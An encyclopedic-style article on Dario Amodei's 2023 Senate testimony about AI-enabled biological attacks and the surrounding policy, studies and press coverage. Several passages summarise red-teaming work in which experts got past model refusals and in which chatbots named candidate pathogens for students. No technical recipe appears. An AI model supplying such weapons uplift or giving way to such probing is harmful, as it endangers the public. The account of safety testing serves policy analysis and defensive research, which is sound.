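# The 2023 US Senate testimony on AI-enabled biological attacks and its effect on policy

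## AI and biosecurity policy before July 2023

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified about the risks of artificial intelligence before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. He forecast that within two to three years AI could supply the expertise that most would-be attackers lack, enabling many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. The US government had long been concerned with biosecurity, the work of preventing the theft, misuse or accidental release of dangerous biological material, but there was hardly any regulation of AI. Only in the few months before the testimony had researchers, members of Congress, the White House and several AI companies begun to address the possibility that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. Some of the policy that followed the testimony was therefore already under way.

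### The technology and the danger

The systems Amodei had in mind are large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which developers train on large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks in words. The training text includes much science, so an LLM can explain biology to a layperson about as readily as tax law. Most developers run their models on their own servers and control who uses them. Some instead publish the trained parameters, or weights, and anyone can then run or alter such an open-weight model outside the developer's control.

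Developers try to stop their models from giving dangerous help by training them to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring users, and limiting access. To test these safeguards, and to learn what a model could do without them, developers use red teaming, in which people (often specialists) deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of the model. This is slow in a subject like biology. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) recommended that subject experts and LLM experts together spend more than 100 hours with a model, partly because the subject experts first have to learn how to prompt it.

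Uplift is harder to establish. It means how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. A model can answer a dangerous question correctly and provide no uplift if the same answer is on the first page of search results. A red teamer who gets a model to give such an answer therefore learns something about its safeguards but not much about the danger. In July 2023, Anthropic had not yet run a proper comparison with a search engine, though it planned to.

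This matters for biological attacks only if a lack of knowledge is part of what holds attackers back, and Amodei told the senators that it is. In the transcript that the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he argued that some steps in making a biological weapon depend on specialised expertise that nobody can find through Google or in a textbook, and that this is one of the things that "currently keeps us safe from attacks". The idea is intuitive, because written instructions leave out the small adjustments and the judgement about why a procedure failed that people learn from practice and from colleagues. An LLM might weaken this barrier by gathering and explaining scattered information, or by answering questions along the way as an experienced colleague would. It is much less obvious that advice in words can replace hands-on skill, and this was an open empirical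 question in 2023. The Congressional Research Service also noted in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) that someone still has to synthesise and evaluate whatever an AI system designs to find out whether it works.

One physical step in making a biological agent involves commercial suppliers, which sell laboratories made-to-order DNA and RNA (nucleic acids) for ordinary research and drug production. In nucleic acid synthesis screening, these suppliers compare the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous agents and check who the customer is. Screening works the same way whether the customer's plan came from a chatbot or their own expertise, which is a large part of why proposals about AI and biology so often focus on DNA orders. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, complicate screening because a seller may have no further orders to check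 once the machine is sold.

### The rules in force

In July 2023, DNA screening in the United States relied on voluntary guidance. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had issued its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) in October 2010, after publishing a draft the previous November and taking comments for 60 days. The draft (Federal Register, 2009) recommended screening the customer, screening the sequence, following up if either screen raised a concern, and consulting government contacts where necessary. HHS wanted to keep dangerous agents from people with malicious intent while burdening research and business as little as possible, and it based the guidance on sellers' existing practices.

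Sellers of synthetic genes were not legally required to follow the HHS guidance, which suggested that they refuse a worrying order and report it to the FBI. Many of the larger companies belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with its own screening protocol. Staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2024), which advises Congress, noted that the government's guidance and the consortium's differed and that both were voluntary. The legally binding part of the system was the Federal Select Agent Program, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, regulates only a list of particularly dangerous agents and toxins.

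HHS promised in 2010 to review its guidance regularly. In *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act*, a one-page summary of their bill, Senators Hickenlooper and Budd (2023) complained that the guidance had not changed since then. They were right about the text in force, but a revision was well advanced. According to HHS (2023), the department asked for public comments in August and November 2020 and published a proposed new version on 29 April 2022. It issued the final version on 13 October 2023, eleven weeks after Amodei's testimony. The testimony did not prompt the revision, which had been under way for almost three years by then, and the proposed version was published before ChatGPT was released.

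There was not even guidance on biological risk for AI models. No federal law or regulation set safety requirements specifically for them, so a company could release a model to the public with no duty to test whether it would help with weapons, or to tell anyone if it did. The closest thing to a federal standard was the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It was also voluntary, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

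### Earlier warnings

By July 2023, Congress had heard about AI and biological weapons several times that year, chiefly from Jason Matheny, president of RAND, a nonprofit that does much of its research for the US government. On 28 February, Matheny told the House intelligence committee that synthetic biology and AI were two significant threats to national security (*RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, 2023). His written statement to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 8 March, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), lists "the design of advanced biological weapons" with cyber weapons and mass disinformation among the dangers for which the country was unprepared. He said AI is difficult for security agencies because private companies drive it, it moves faster than government,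 most people able to assess it work in industry, and it leaves few of the traces that intelligence services use to tell harmless activity from hostile. His eight recommendations included considering a regulatory framework for AI, considering whether to track where high-performance computing hardware goes and how people use it, and spending more on biosecurity and biodefence.

Matheny returned to the subject on 19 April, before a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said he worried about the use of AI to develop new cyber weapons and bioweapons "for which we don't have reliable defenses". He thought this would most likely happen through models stolen from the United States or built with American technology.

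Matheny warned senators about AI and bioweapons more than four months before the testimony, but his concern differed from Amodei's. He worried about AI designing pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature", and the adversaries he named were states (China and Russia). Amodei forecast that more people could become able to attempt an attack, because a chatbot might soon make up for an amateur's lack of training. Matheny had not raised that possibility with the senators.

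Evidence closer to that claim came from OpenAI, which published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. A system card describes a model's risks and the tests behind its release. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described how OpenAI had given hand-picked experts a pre-release version for "intentional probing". Three pages of the card cover the proliferation of weapons, including biological ones, and whether the model could give useful information to people trying to develop or acquire them. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4 could locate public but hard-to-find information, explain it in terms a non-expert could follow, and shorten research compared with a search engine. OpenAI also concluded that access to the model alone was not enough for someone to produce a weapon. The card put the basic concern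 on the public record, though it was a company's account of its own product and its comparison with search was informal.

In June 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking several chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. Within the hour, the chatbots named four candidate pathogens and gave general guidance on how a person might obtain them. The exercise showed that the chatbots' safeguards at the time did not stop beginners from getting this information. It had no comparison group using the internet alone, so it could not measure how much the chatbots helped beyond what students could find online, and no one attempted any laboratory work.

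### The July 2023 bills

In the week before the testimony, members of both parties introduced four proposals on AI, biosecurity and gene synthesis. The main sponsors were Senators Ed Markey (D-Massachusetts) and Ted Budd (R-North Carolina) and Representative Anna Eshoo (D-California).

| Proposal | Introduced (2023) | Sponsors | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (S. 2399, H.R. 4704) | House 18 July, Senate 19 July | Markey and Budd; in the House, Eshoo, Dan Crenshaw and three others | HHS assesses whether AI could help develop pathogens or biological or chemical weapons |
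| Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act (S. 2346) | 18 July | Budd and Markey | HHS writes a strategy on AI threats to health security within 180 days |
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act (S. 2400, H.R. 4702) | House 18 July, Senate 19 July | Markey; in the House, Eshoo | HHS makes screening mandatory |
| Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act (S. 2356) | 18 July | John Hickenlooper and Budd | HHS updates its 2010 guidance within a year |

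The first of these bills, the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), is closest to Amodei's subject. It names "open-source artificial intelligence models and large language models" and covers both unintentional and intentional development of dangerous agents. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the bill (2023) dates it to 19 July, although Markey's office announced it on 18 July, the date that LegiScan (2023), a legislative tracking service, gives for the House version. The strategy bill, *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2023), would have had HHS plan for AI being used to develop biological weapons and to design viruses and bacteria that resist treatment. Neither bill would have placed any duty on AI companies.

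Senator Markey's office (2023) explained the two bills by citing "increasing warnings" that AI might let malicious actors design dangerous weapons "with limited technical knowledge". Amodei's forecast, given a week later, rested on the same premise but added a date. Four outside organisations, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, endorsed the risk assessment bill, so the idea already had organised support.

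The two gene synthesis bills differed on whether screening should be mandatory. The *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (2023) would have had HHS update its recommendations, extend them to synthesis equipment, and keep a current list of worrying sequences, but compliance would have remained voluntary. Markey's *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023) would have had HHS require sellers and makers of synthesis equipment to screen, and verify that they did. Recipients of federal funds could have bought only from verified suppliers, and those who broke the rule would have risked losing federal research money. According to ProPublica's page on the House version, *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023), Eshoo introduced it on 18 July, a week before the hearing. Later policy also used federal purchasing to force screening.

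On 20 July the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions advanced parts of these bills in a renewal of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, a central statute on health emergencies. Senator Markey's office (2023) announced that the renewal included his language directing the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to report on the health risks of AI, and HHS to update its screening guidance.

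### What a subcommittee hearing can do

At a congressional hearing, members collect evidence by questioning invited witnesses, who may speak under oath (as Amodei did), and publish the exchange as an official record. A hearing can draw press attention to a problem and put a company on record about its own products, but it does not bind federal agencies or the companies whose executives testify. A subcommittee cannot make law. A bill normally has to pass the full committee with jurisdiction over it, then both chambers, and then go to the president. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, told the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law that he wanted to use the session "to write real laws, enforceable laws". Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, answered that in his time in the Senate he had seen plenty of talk about big technology companies and "absolutely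 zero movement" towards putting meaningful legislation to a vote.

Another obstacle on biology was that the senators Amodei addressed did not control the July bills, which were the closest to his subject. Those bills had gone to the health committee in the Senate and to Energy and Commerce in the House, and none of their Senate sponsors sat on Blumenthal's subcommittee.

### The White House commitments of 21 July

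On 21 July 2023, four days before the hearing, the Biden administration also announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The first is to red-team new models inside and outside the company, with "significant attention" to several dangers. The first of these is biological, chemical and radiological risks, including the ways in which AI can "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The companies also agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and publish safety evaluations as far as they responsibly could.

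The commitments on particular models applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, which left out GPT-4 and Claude 2. None of the commitments carried penalties, and the administration itself called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Opening the hearing, Blumenthal praised them but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". Later evidence partly supports his criticism. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the original seven companies and nine later signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent overall and 17 per cent on protecting model weights. OpenAI had the highest overall score, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 per cent. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight headings, so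 a low score may reflect a lack of disclosure as much as a lack of action. But nobody had set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments, which is the flaw that Wang and colleagues stressed.

The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, added that the administration was already developing an executive order on AI. So by 21 July the federal government had described the biological risk in writing, in terms close to Amodei's, and had begun work on what would become its main response. Anthropic's influence began before Amodei's testimony on 25 July, however. The company had advocated for the commitments as well as signing them, and Amodei told the subcommittee that it had already briefed a number of US officials on its biology research.

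## The hearing of 25 July 2023

### The subcommittee and the witnesses

Amodei testified before a Senate subcommittee that, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, deals with the law on technology and social media, including privacy and civil rights. The hearing was the subcommittee's second on the oversight of AI. The first was on 16 May 2023, according to *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn.

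Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had both been state attorneys general. A few weeks earlier they had introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields social media companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Blumenthal wanted a new federal body to license high-risk AI development and pay for research into countermeasures. Hawley's priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and he dwelt most on the danger of two or three giant companies controlling the technology. Three more of the subcommittee's eleven members attended: the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Jon Ossoff and the Republican Marsha Blackburn.

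Amodei, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, was the only witness who ran an AI company. His company, Anthropic, had released its model Claude 2 that month. The other two witnesses were academics. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, had spent a decade studying how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. All three had signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

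### The biological claim step by step

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by how soon he expected them. He described bias, misinformation and threats to privacy as present or imminent. He placed the misuse of models that had become good at science and engineering two to three years away, and the loss of control of autonomous systems further off. He named cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology as well as biology as areas where models could be misused, but reported research only on biology.

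Amodei's argument starts from the claim that some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that nobody can get from Google or a textbook. This claim rests on the judgement of Anthropic and the biosecurity experts who worked with it. Amodei did not name the experts or identify the steps. He presented the need for this expertise as only one of the country's protections, which allows for other barriers, such as materials, equipment and laboratory practice.

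He then reported that the models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". His evidence was a six-month study in which Anthropic and the experts tested whether current systems could supply some of the harder parts. This is the only part of his argument that rests on Anthropic's own testing, and the senators heard the result without the method or any figures. These limits matter because an expert can spot and discard a wrong answer, but a novice who gets a mixture of right and wrong answers may be no better off than before.

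The forecast is an extrapolation. Amodei wrote that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every year. Together these rates give a roughly 6- to 20-fold increase each year, which compounds to between 32- and 400-fold over two years and between about 180- and 8,000-fold over three. Even at the low end of these estimates, the models of 2025 or 2026 would be very different from those the senators knew.

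The figures do not show how much each increase adds to a model's biological ability. Amodei had been among the first researchers to document the smooth improvement of AI systems, in 2018, and he said he had seen the trend hold many times since. But his example of a sudden new ability was telling a good joke, which people had thought absurd for a machine two years earlier. He gave the senators no measurements of how well successive models had done on the biological steps, and extrapolating to "all the missing pieces" requires evidence of that kind. He also did not explain how a model trained on text would acquire what people learn only by doing.

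Russell (2023), another witness, wrote in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* that more data and computing power were unlikely by themselves to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant respect. He thought several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing. A model could fill gaps in an attacker's knowledge while falling far short of general intelligence, so this is not a direct objection to Amodei. Russell also warned the senators against complacency, reminding them that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

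Amodei concluded that many more actors could then carry out large-scale attacks. He offered no separate evidence for this step, which follows only if lack of expertise is the main obstacle for people who already want to attack and could obtain everything else. He did not address the open question of laboratory skill in his statements.

The two academics, Bengio and Russell, shared Amodei's concern but not his forecast. Bengio (2023) argued in his written testimony that AI was lowering the barrier to dangerous research and would put it within reach of far more non-experts. He thought deliberate misuse was already possible with existing systems. Russell listed biosecurity among the risks of current AI. Both relied on published work, including the classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so readers could judge its weaknesses. Their testimony showed that people outside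 Anthropic shared the concern, but it did little to confirm Amodei's dates.

### The written and spoken versions

Amodei submitted a six-page statement and then spoke for a few minutes. His written and spoken claims about biological attacks are similar but differ on the points that matter most for judging them.

| Part of the claim | Written statement | Spoken statement |
|---|---|---|
| Models of 2023 | Fill in some steps, incompletely and unreliably | The same |
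| In two to three years | A "substantial risk" that AI can fill in everything missing, if "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" are not in place | A "substantial risk" that AI can fill in everything missing, with no condition |
| Result | More actors with the "technical capability" for a large-scale attack | More actors able "to carry out" large-scale attacks |

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), made separately for the website Tech Policy Press, also lacks the condition, so its absence is not a transcription error. Amodei was summarizing a long document, so the omission may mean little about his views. He immediately went on to describe Anthropic's own safeguards and to say that private action was not enough, which implies that public action could reduce the danger.

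Still, the written and spoken forecasts differ. In writing, Amodei predicted what would happen without adequate safeguards. If developers install them and amateurs get no useful help, the written forecast has not failed, because its condition was not met, but the same outcome would count against the spoken one. The written forecast is also harder to assess because Amodei did not say which safeguards would be "appropriate" or how many developers would need them, and he expected that some would not behave responsibly.

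The wording shifted again about halfway through the questions, when Amodei told Blumenthal that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", a stronger claim than a substantial risk. Blumenthal had already given a shorter period in his opening remarks, before any witness had spoken. He said that several of them put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less.

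Amodei gave the most specific dates near the end of the hearing, when Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Amodei asked for testing, said there was not much time, and added that on biological risk he "would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". The first two dates match the two to three years in his statement, counted from July 2023, and the third is earlier. He gave no probability for any of them. In the next sentence he repeated a form of the condition, saying that without things in place to restrain AI systems "we're going to have a really bad time".

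### What Amodei asked for

Amodei presented his three recommendations as parts of a single plan. Securing the supply chain would protect the American lead in AI, which would give the country time to impose strict standards on its own companies. Better measurement would make those standards effective.

Amodei used "supply chain" to mean everything from the machines that make computer chips, through the chips, to finished models on company servers. Thieves could copy a finished model, or a developer could release it without control, so he wanted companies like his own to meet stringent cybersecurity standards. Anthropic published a blog post on securing models the same day. This recommendation is relevant to biological attacks mainly because someone could run a stolen model without its developer's safeguards, but Amodei was at least as concerned with keeping the technology from rival states.

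Amodei's plan centred on testing. New and more powerful models would have to pass safety tests during training and again before release, with outside testers and government national security experts taking part. Biological misuse would be among the top priorities, and the same system could cover bias, privacy, child safety and a model's ability to escape human control. Amodei compared this to the rules for cars and aircraft. The White House commitments of 21 July already obliged some companies to test, but he wanted legislation to require testing of all models and set standards they had to meet. He accepted that this might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that the slowdown might be necessary. In June 2026 he was still calling for government control, arguing that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO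 says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Amodei acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to test these systems well. Developers often learned what a model could do wrong only after releasing it widely, which mandatory tests were meant to avoid. He recommended funding measurement, chiefly at NIST and through the proposed National AI Research Resource, a public research facility that could support work on testing. He told Blumenthal that without good measurement, a regulatory system would be "a rubber stamp". He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as it happened fast. Bengio and Russell both wanted a dedicated agency.

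All three recommendations concerned AI models and the hardware behind them. Amodei did not ask for DNA-order screening, and no senator or witness mentioned DNA orders aloud, despite the previous week's bills. The omission is understandable in a hearing on AI regulation, but less so given the forecast of two to three years, because sellers already screened voluntarily and the tests he wanted had not yet been invented. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI had signed an open letter urging Congress to act on screening.

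### What the senators asked

Most of the hearing, which lasted two and a quarter hours, covered subjects other than biological attacks. Blumenthal first asked about threats to the 2024 elections. Amodei described the written principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow, which include not generating misinformation, and supported a legal duty to label AI-generated content. Klobuchar then raised fake videos of candidates, telephone scams that imitate a relative's voice, and researchers' access to social media data. Blackburn asked about privacy and about musicians whose work AI systems imitate. Ossoff asked no questions, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's published record.

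Hawley first pressed Amodei on Google's investment in Anthropic, which the press had reported as $300 million for at least a tenth of the company. Amodei agreed this sounded broadly right but said Google controlled no board seats. Later Hawley asked where companies make advanced chips and what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply. He also entered into the record a Wall Street Journal article about Kenyan contractors who had screened violent and sexual text for OpenAI, some for less than two dollars an hour. Amodei replied that Anthropic's training method reduced the need for such work, because one copy of a model helps train another.

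Biology came up mostly because Amodei kept returning to it. When Hawley asked about chips, Amodei said he thought new American factories would take five to seven years, while "some of these very scary applications" were two to three years away. When Blumenthal asked whether companies should have to report serious failures, Amodei supported the idea and gave the biological work as an example. Anthropic was trying out a process for telling other AI companies about dangers it found. He described this as voluntary and said that much of the necessary legal framework did not exist.

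Nobody asked which steps the models could fill in, how Anthropic had checked the answers, or why the improvement was expected to continue. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks so that senators could send written questions, but the published volume's table of contents lists none. The forecast therefore entered the record almost without challenge. The senators were not specialists and had several urgent subjects to cover in one afternoon, so the lack of challenge is weak evidence that they found the forecast convincing.

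Blumenthal came closest to examining the evidence when he asked about who does the testing. He contrasted Anthropic, which used leading biosecurity experts, with a company he did not name that had "basically used graduate students" for the same task. No law required either, and he asked whether Congress should set qualifications for testers.

Amodei said he was "spiritually" aligned with the idea but declined to criticise other companies. He said a test can look reliable and turn out not to be, even when the people running it mean well. In biology, the key had been to use world experts and concentrate on a few things, though he said the key might be different in other fields. He endorsed a high level of expertise but thought it more important that the rules could change as testers learned. He compared this to the early years of aviation, when people looking at a large new machine had little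 idea what would make it crash. He said new knowledge about crashes should pass automatically into the rules, though he did not know the best way to arrange it.

Blumenthal took the exchange as a case for legislation, since a voluntary promise to test lets a company choose cheap testers. The choice of testers does matter, because experts are better than students at recognising when a model has given a correct answer that is hard to find elsewhere. But the forecast was about untrained people, and nobody at the hearing proposed measuring how much a model would help them.

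### The exchange on open-weight models

Blumenthal's last main question was about open-weight models. He and Hawley had written to Meta about its model LLaMA, whose first version had leaked. He saw advantages for research in such models, but he noted that people had adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent.

Bengio, who described himself as a lifelong advocate of open source, thought a small minority of software was too dangerous to publish. He said bad actors could use a powerful open model with little expertise or computing power. He had explained earlier in the session that training such a model might cost a hundred million dollars, but adapting a published one to a new purpose is very cheap. He wanted the government to define which systems are dangerous and to update the definition as the technology changed.

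Amodei said that open source was good for most of science, that small and medium-sized models had benefits which might outweigh their risks, and that the risks from the open models released so far were "relatively limited". He objected to where open release was heading. A company that runs its own model can monitor how people use it, change what it will do and cut off users who abuse it, but he said it can do none of these things after an uncontrolled release. He challenged supporters of open release to find safeguards that users could not easily remove. He also thought "open source" was the wrong name for models that large companies spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

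His written forecast made the danger depend on whether safeguards are in place, and powerful open-weight models are the hardest case because users can remove the safeguards. His written statement lists three ways around responsible developers: stealing a model, building one from scratch, and repurposing an open model "if powerful enough open-source models become available". He did not ask the senators for a ban on open models. In July 2026 he again denied wanting one, and called for mandatory safety testing of both open and closed models before release, as Shepard and Eastland reported for Bloomberg.

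Russell added that the law should make it possible to trace a harmful output back to the model that produced it. He also wanted to settle who is liable. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets, he said, a warning on the packet would not excuse the company if a customer built a bomb.

### Press coverage

Reporters gave the biological claim far more prominence than the senators' questions had, partly because Amodei had concentrated on it in his short opening statement. Bartz (2023), in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, reported for Reuters that AI could help otherwise unskilled people to develop biological weapons. She quoted Amodei's finding that current tools could fill in some of the steps, but ended the quotation before "incompletely and unreliably" and left out his estimate of two to three years. She did report that Amodei thought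 AI could not yet help to build such a weapon and that he called the risk "medium-term".

The Washington Post's headline, *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* (2023), attributed the warning to all three witnesses. The article, which the Press Herald in Maine also carried, reported Amodei's fear that AI could be used to create dangerous viruses "in as little as two years", the shortest period his statement allowed. It also described attackers using AI to bypass "tight industry controls", which Amodei had not mentioned; he had talked about missing knowledge. But the Post was the most sceptical of the outlets. It noted that other researchers rejected short timelines for superhuman AI, that talking up the technology could help companies sell it, and that Anthropic had taken about $300 million from Google.

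Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened with the prospect of machines overtaking human intelligence and helping to produce weapons of mass destruction, then summarised his recommendations. The Washington Times (2023) and Fox News were more exact about the claim. The Washington Times kept both the qualification and the dates, and added that Anthropic had warned the UN Security Council of the same threat earlier in July. Fox News quoted most of the spoken passage and set out all three recommendations. None of these reporters mentioned the condition in the written statement, though the Post quoted Amodei's later warning about having nothing in place to restrain AI systems.

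Specialist publications focused on other parts of the hearing. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, covered Russell's and Bengio's proposals for regulation. In the general press, however, Reuters' *Alarmed by AI's potential, US Senate to summon experts*, published on 28 July 2023, linked senators' alarm about a biological weapon to an announcement by Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, that the Senate would call in developers, executives and experts later in the year. At the hearing, Klobuchar had praised Schumer's work on AI before Amodei testified.

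## The detail withheld and the private briefings

Amodei told the senators that he would describe Anthropic's biological research "at a very coarse level of detail", and offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted more. Anthropic published its post on red teaming for frontier threats the next day, 26 July 2023, so the senators did not have it when they asked their questions. The post describes the research in a little more detail than the testimony and is more cautious about the results.

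### What Anthropic published

Amodei told the senators that the study took six months. In the post, Anthropic added that it spent more than 150 hours with "top biosecurity experts", who questioned the model, learned to get past its refusals and judged its answers. The experts used a private interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public product. The company also developed quantitative tests of the model's abilities but published no scores.

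A hundred and fifty hours is about four weeks' work for one person, or under six hours a week over six months. That is enough for specialists to find out whether a model knows their field, and it is more than the 100 hours Anthropic recommended for such projects. But a senator who heard Amodei call the study "intensive" and mention "six months" could easily have imagined something much bigger.

The post describes the limits of 2023 models more openly than the testimony did. The model often produced expert-level knowledge in some of the areas the experts studied, but not in most. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with internet access alone, and do things otherwise out of reach. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It saw signs that larger models did better, and it expected the danger in two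 to three years "rather than five or more". Amodei had given the senators the same timeline and called current models unreliable, but had not told them that the present effect was probably small.

Anthropic reported success with two safeguards, both of which it had added to its public model. Changes in training helped the model tell harmful uses of biology from harmless ones. Classifiers, which are separate programs that filter text, made it harder to collect the long series of accurate answers an attacker would need. Anthropic wrote that the training changes "meaningfully" reduced harmful outputs but gave no figure. A figure would have helped readers judge Amodei's forecast, because the written version applies only if adequate safeguards are missing.

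Anthropic did not disclose how many experts took part, how many questions or tasks they set, how they graded the answers, or how often the model was right. It did not name the firm that supplied the expertise. It also gave no comparison with a search engine, because it had not made one. In its post, Anthropic called that comparison a "very important experiment" to run repeatedly in future. The post's most important claim for policy, that a model could help an attacker more than the internet alone, was therefore an expert judgement that had not been tested by measurement.

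### What the contractor disclosed in December

Five months later, Gryphon Scientific, the firm that had done the testing, disclosed more of its method. Gryphon was a biosecurity consultancy led by Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. In December 2023 he took part in one of Schumer's Senate forums on AI. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) explained that his team had written several dozen questions about knowledge gaps an attacker would have to fill. LLMs can answer the same question differently each time, so the team asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always.

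Gryphon and the developers then tested versions of the models that simulated what had been available several months or a year earlier. They asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that the next generation of models, possibly as early as 2024, would make far fewer mistakes. He thought the same study would probably have found little risk a year earlier.

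Amodei's forecast had extrapolated from chips and algorithms, whereas Gryphon had measured a trend on the biological questions themselves. That trend covered only about a year, and Casagrande gave no actual rates. He also did not date the test, so Anthropic may not have had the result when Amodei testified. Like Anthropic, Casagrande openly acknowledged the main gap, which was that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to show how much LLMs help beyond ordinary tools. A small trial by his firm and RAND had used too few teams to settle the question.

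### The private channel

Anthropic had been briefing people privately for months before Amodei made his offer to the senators. He wrote that the company had recently briefed US officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". This is Anthropic's own account of their reaction, and Amodei did not name the officials or their agencies. The reaction also does not show that any of the officials checked the results.

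At least one senator heard more than the public did. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal refers to an earlier conversation in which Amodei told him how Anthropic tested its model. Blumenthal's remark about a rival that used graduate students seems to have come from the same conversation. The private talk improved the public hearing a little because it led to the only question about who does the testing, but Amodei's answer gave no further detail about the study.

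The best-known briefing took place in spring 2023, in April according to Bloomberg's podcast page. Casagrande took a small black box into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. He was there to tell what Bloomberg called "a room full of US officials" how AI could help people make dangerous viruses.

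*Biological weapons from AI?*, a post on the chemistry blog Chemjobber (2024), quoted more of the Bloomberg story, which reported that Anthropic let Casagrande brief the government freely on his findings. To make his point, he turned to Kevin Esvelt, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had co-written the classroom exercise there. Esvelt bought synthetic DNA for one of the pathogens Claude had suggested. The material was not infectious without skilled laboratory work.

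The blogger wrote that synthetic DNA on its own proves so little that Casagrande "may as well have brought a raw steak". He thought university libraries were probably a better source for anyone who wanted to make such a weapon. This is a fair objection to treating the box as evidence about chatbots, since the tubes would have looked the same if Casagrande had taken the idea from a textbook. The purchase is somewhat better evidence about the DNA trade, but the buyer was a professor with an obvious professional reason to order DNA, which makes him a poor stand-in for an untrained attacker. Officials could reasonably have left the room worried about DNA orders, a subject that Amodei did not raise with the senators three months later.

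In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, published in *Time*, security specialists Hersman and Nelson (2026) later retold the story as a message about how rapidly AI had "collapsed the barriers" to engineering biological weapons. They did not mention the professor who placed the order or the laboratory work still to be done.

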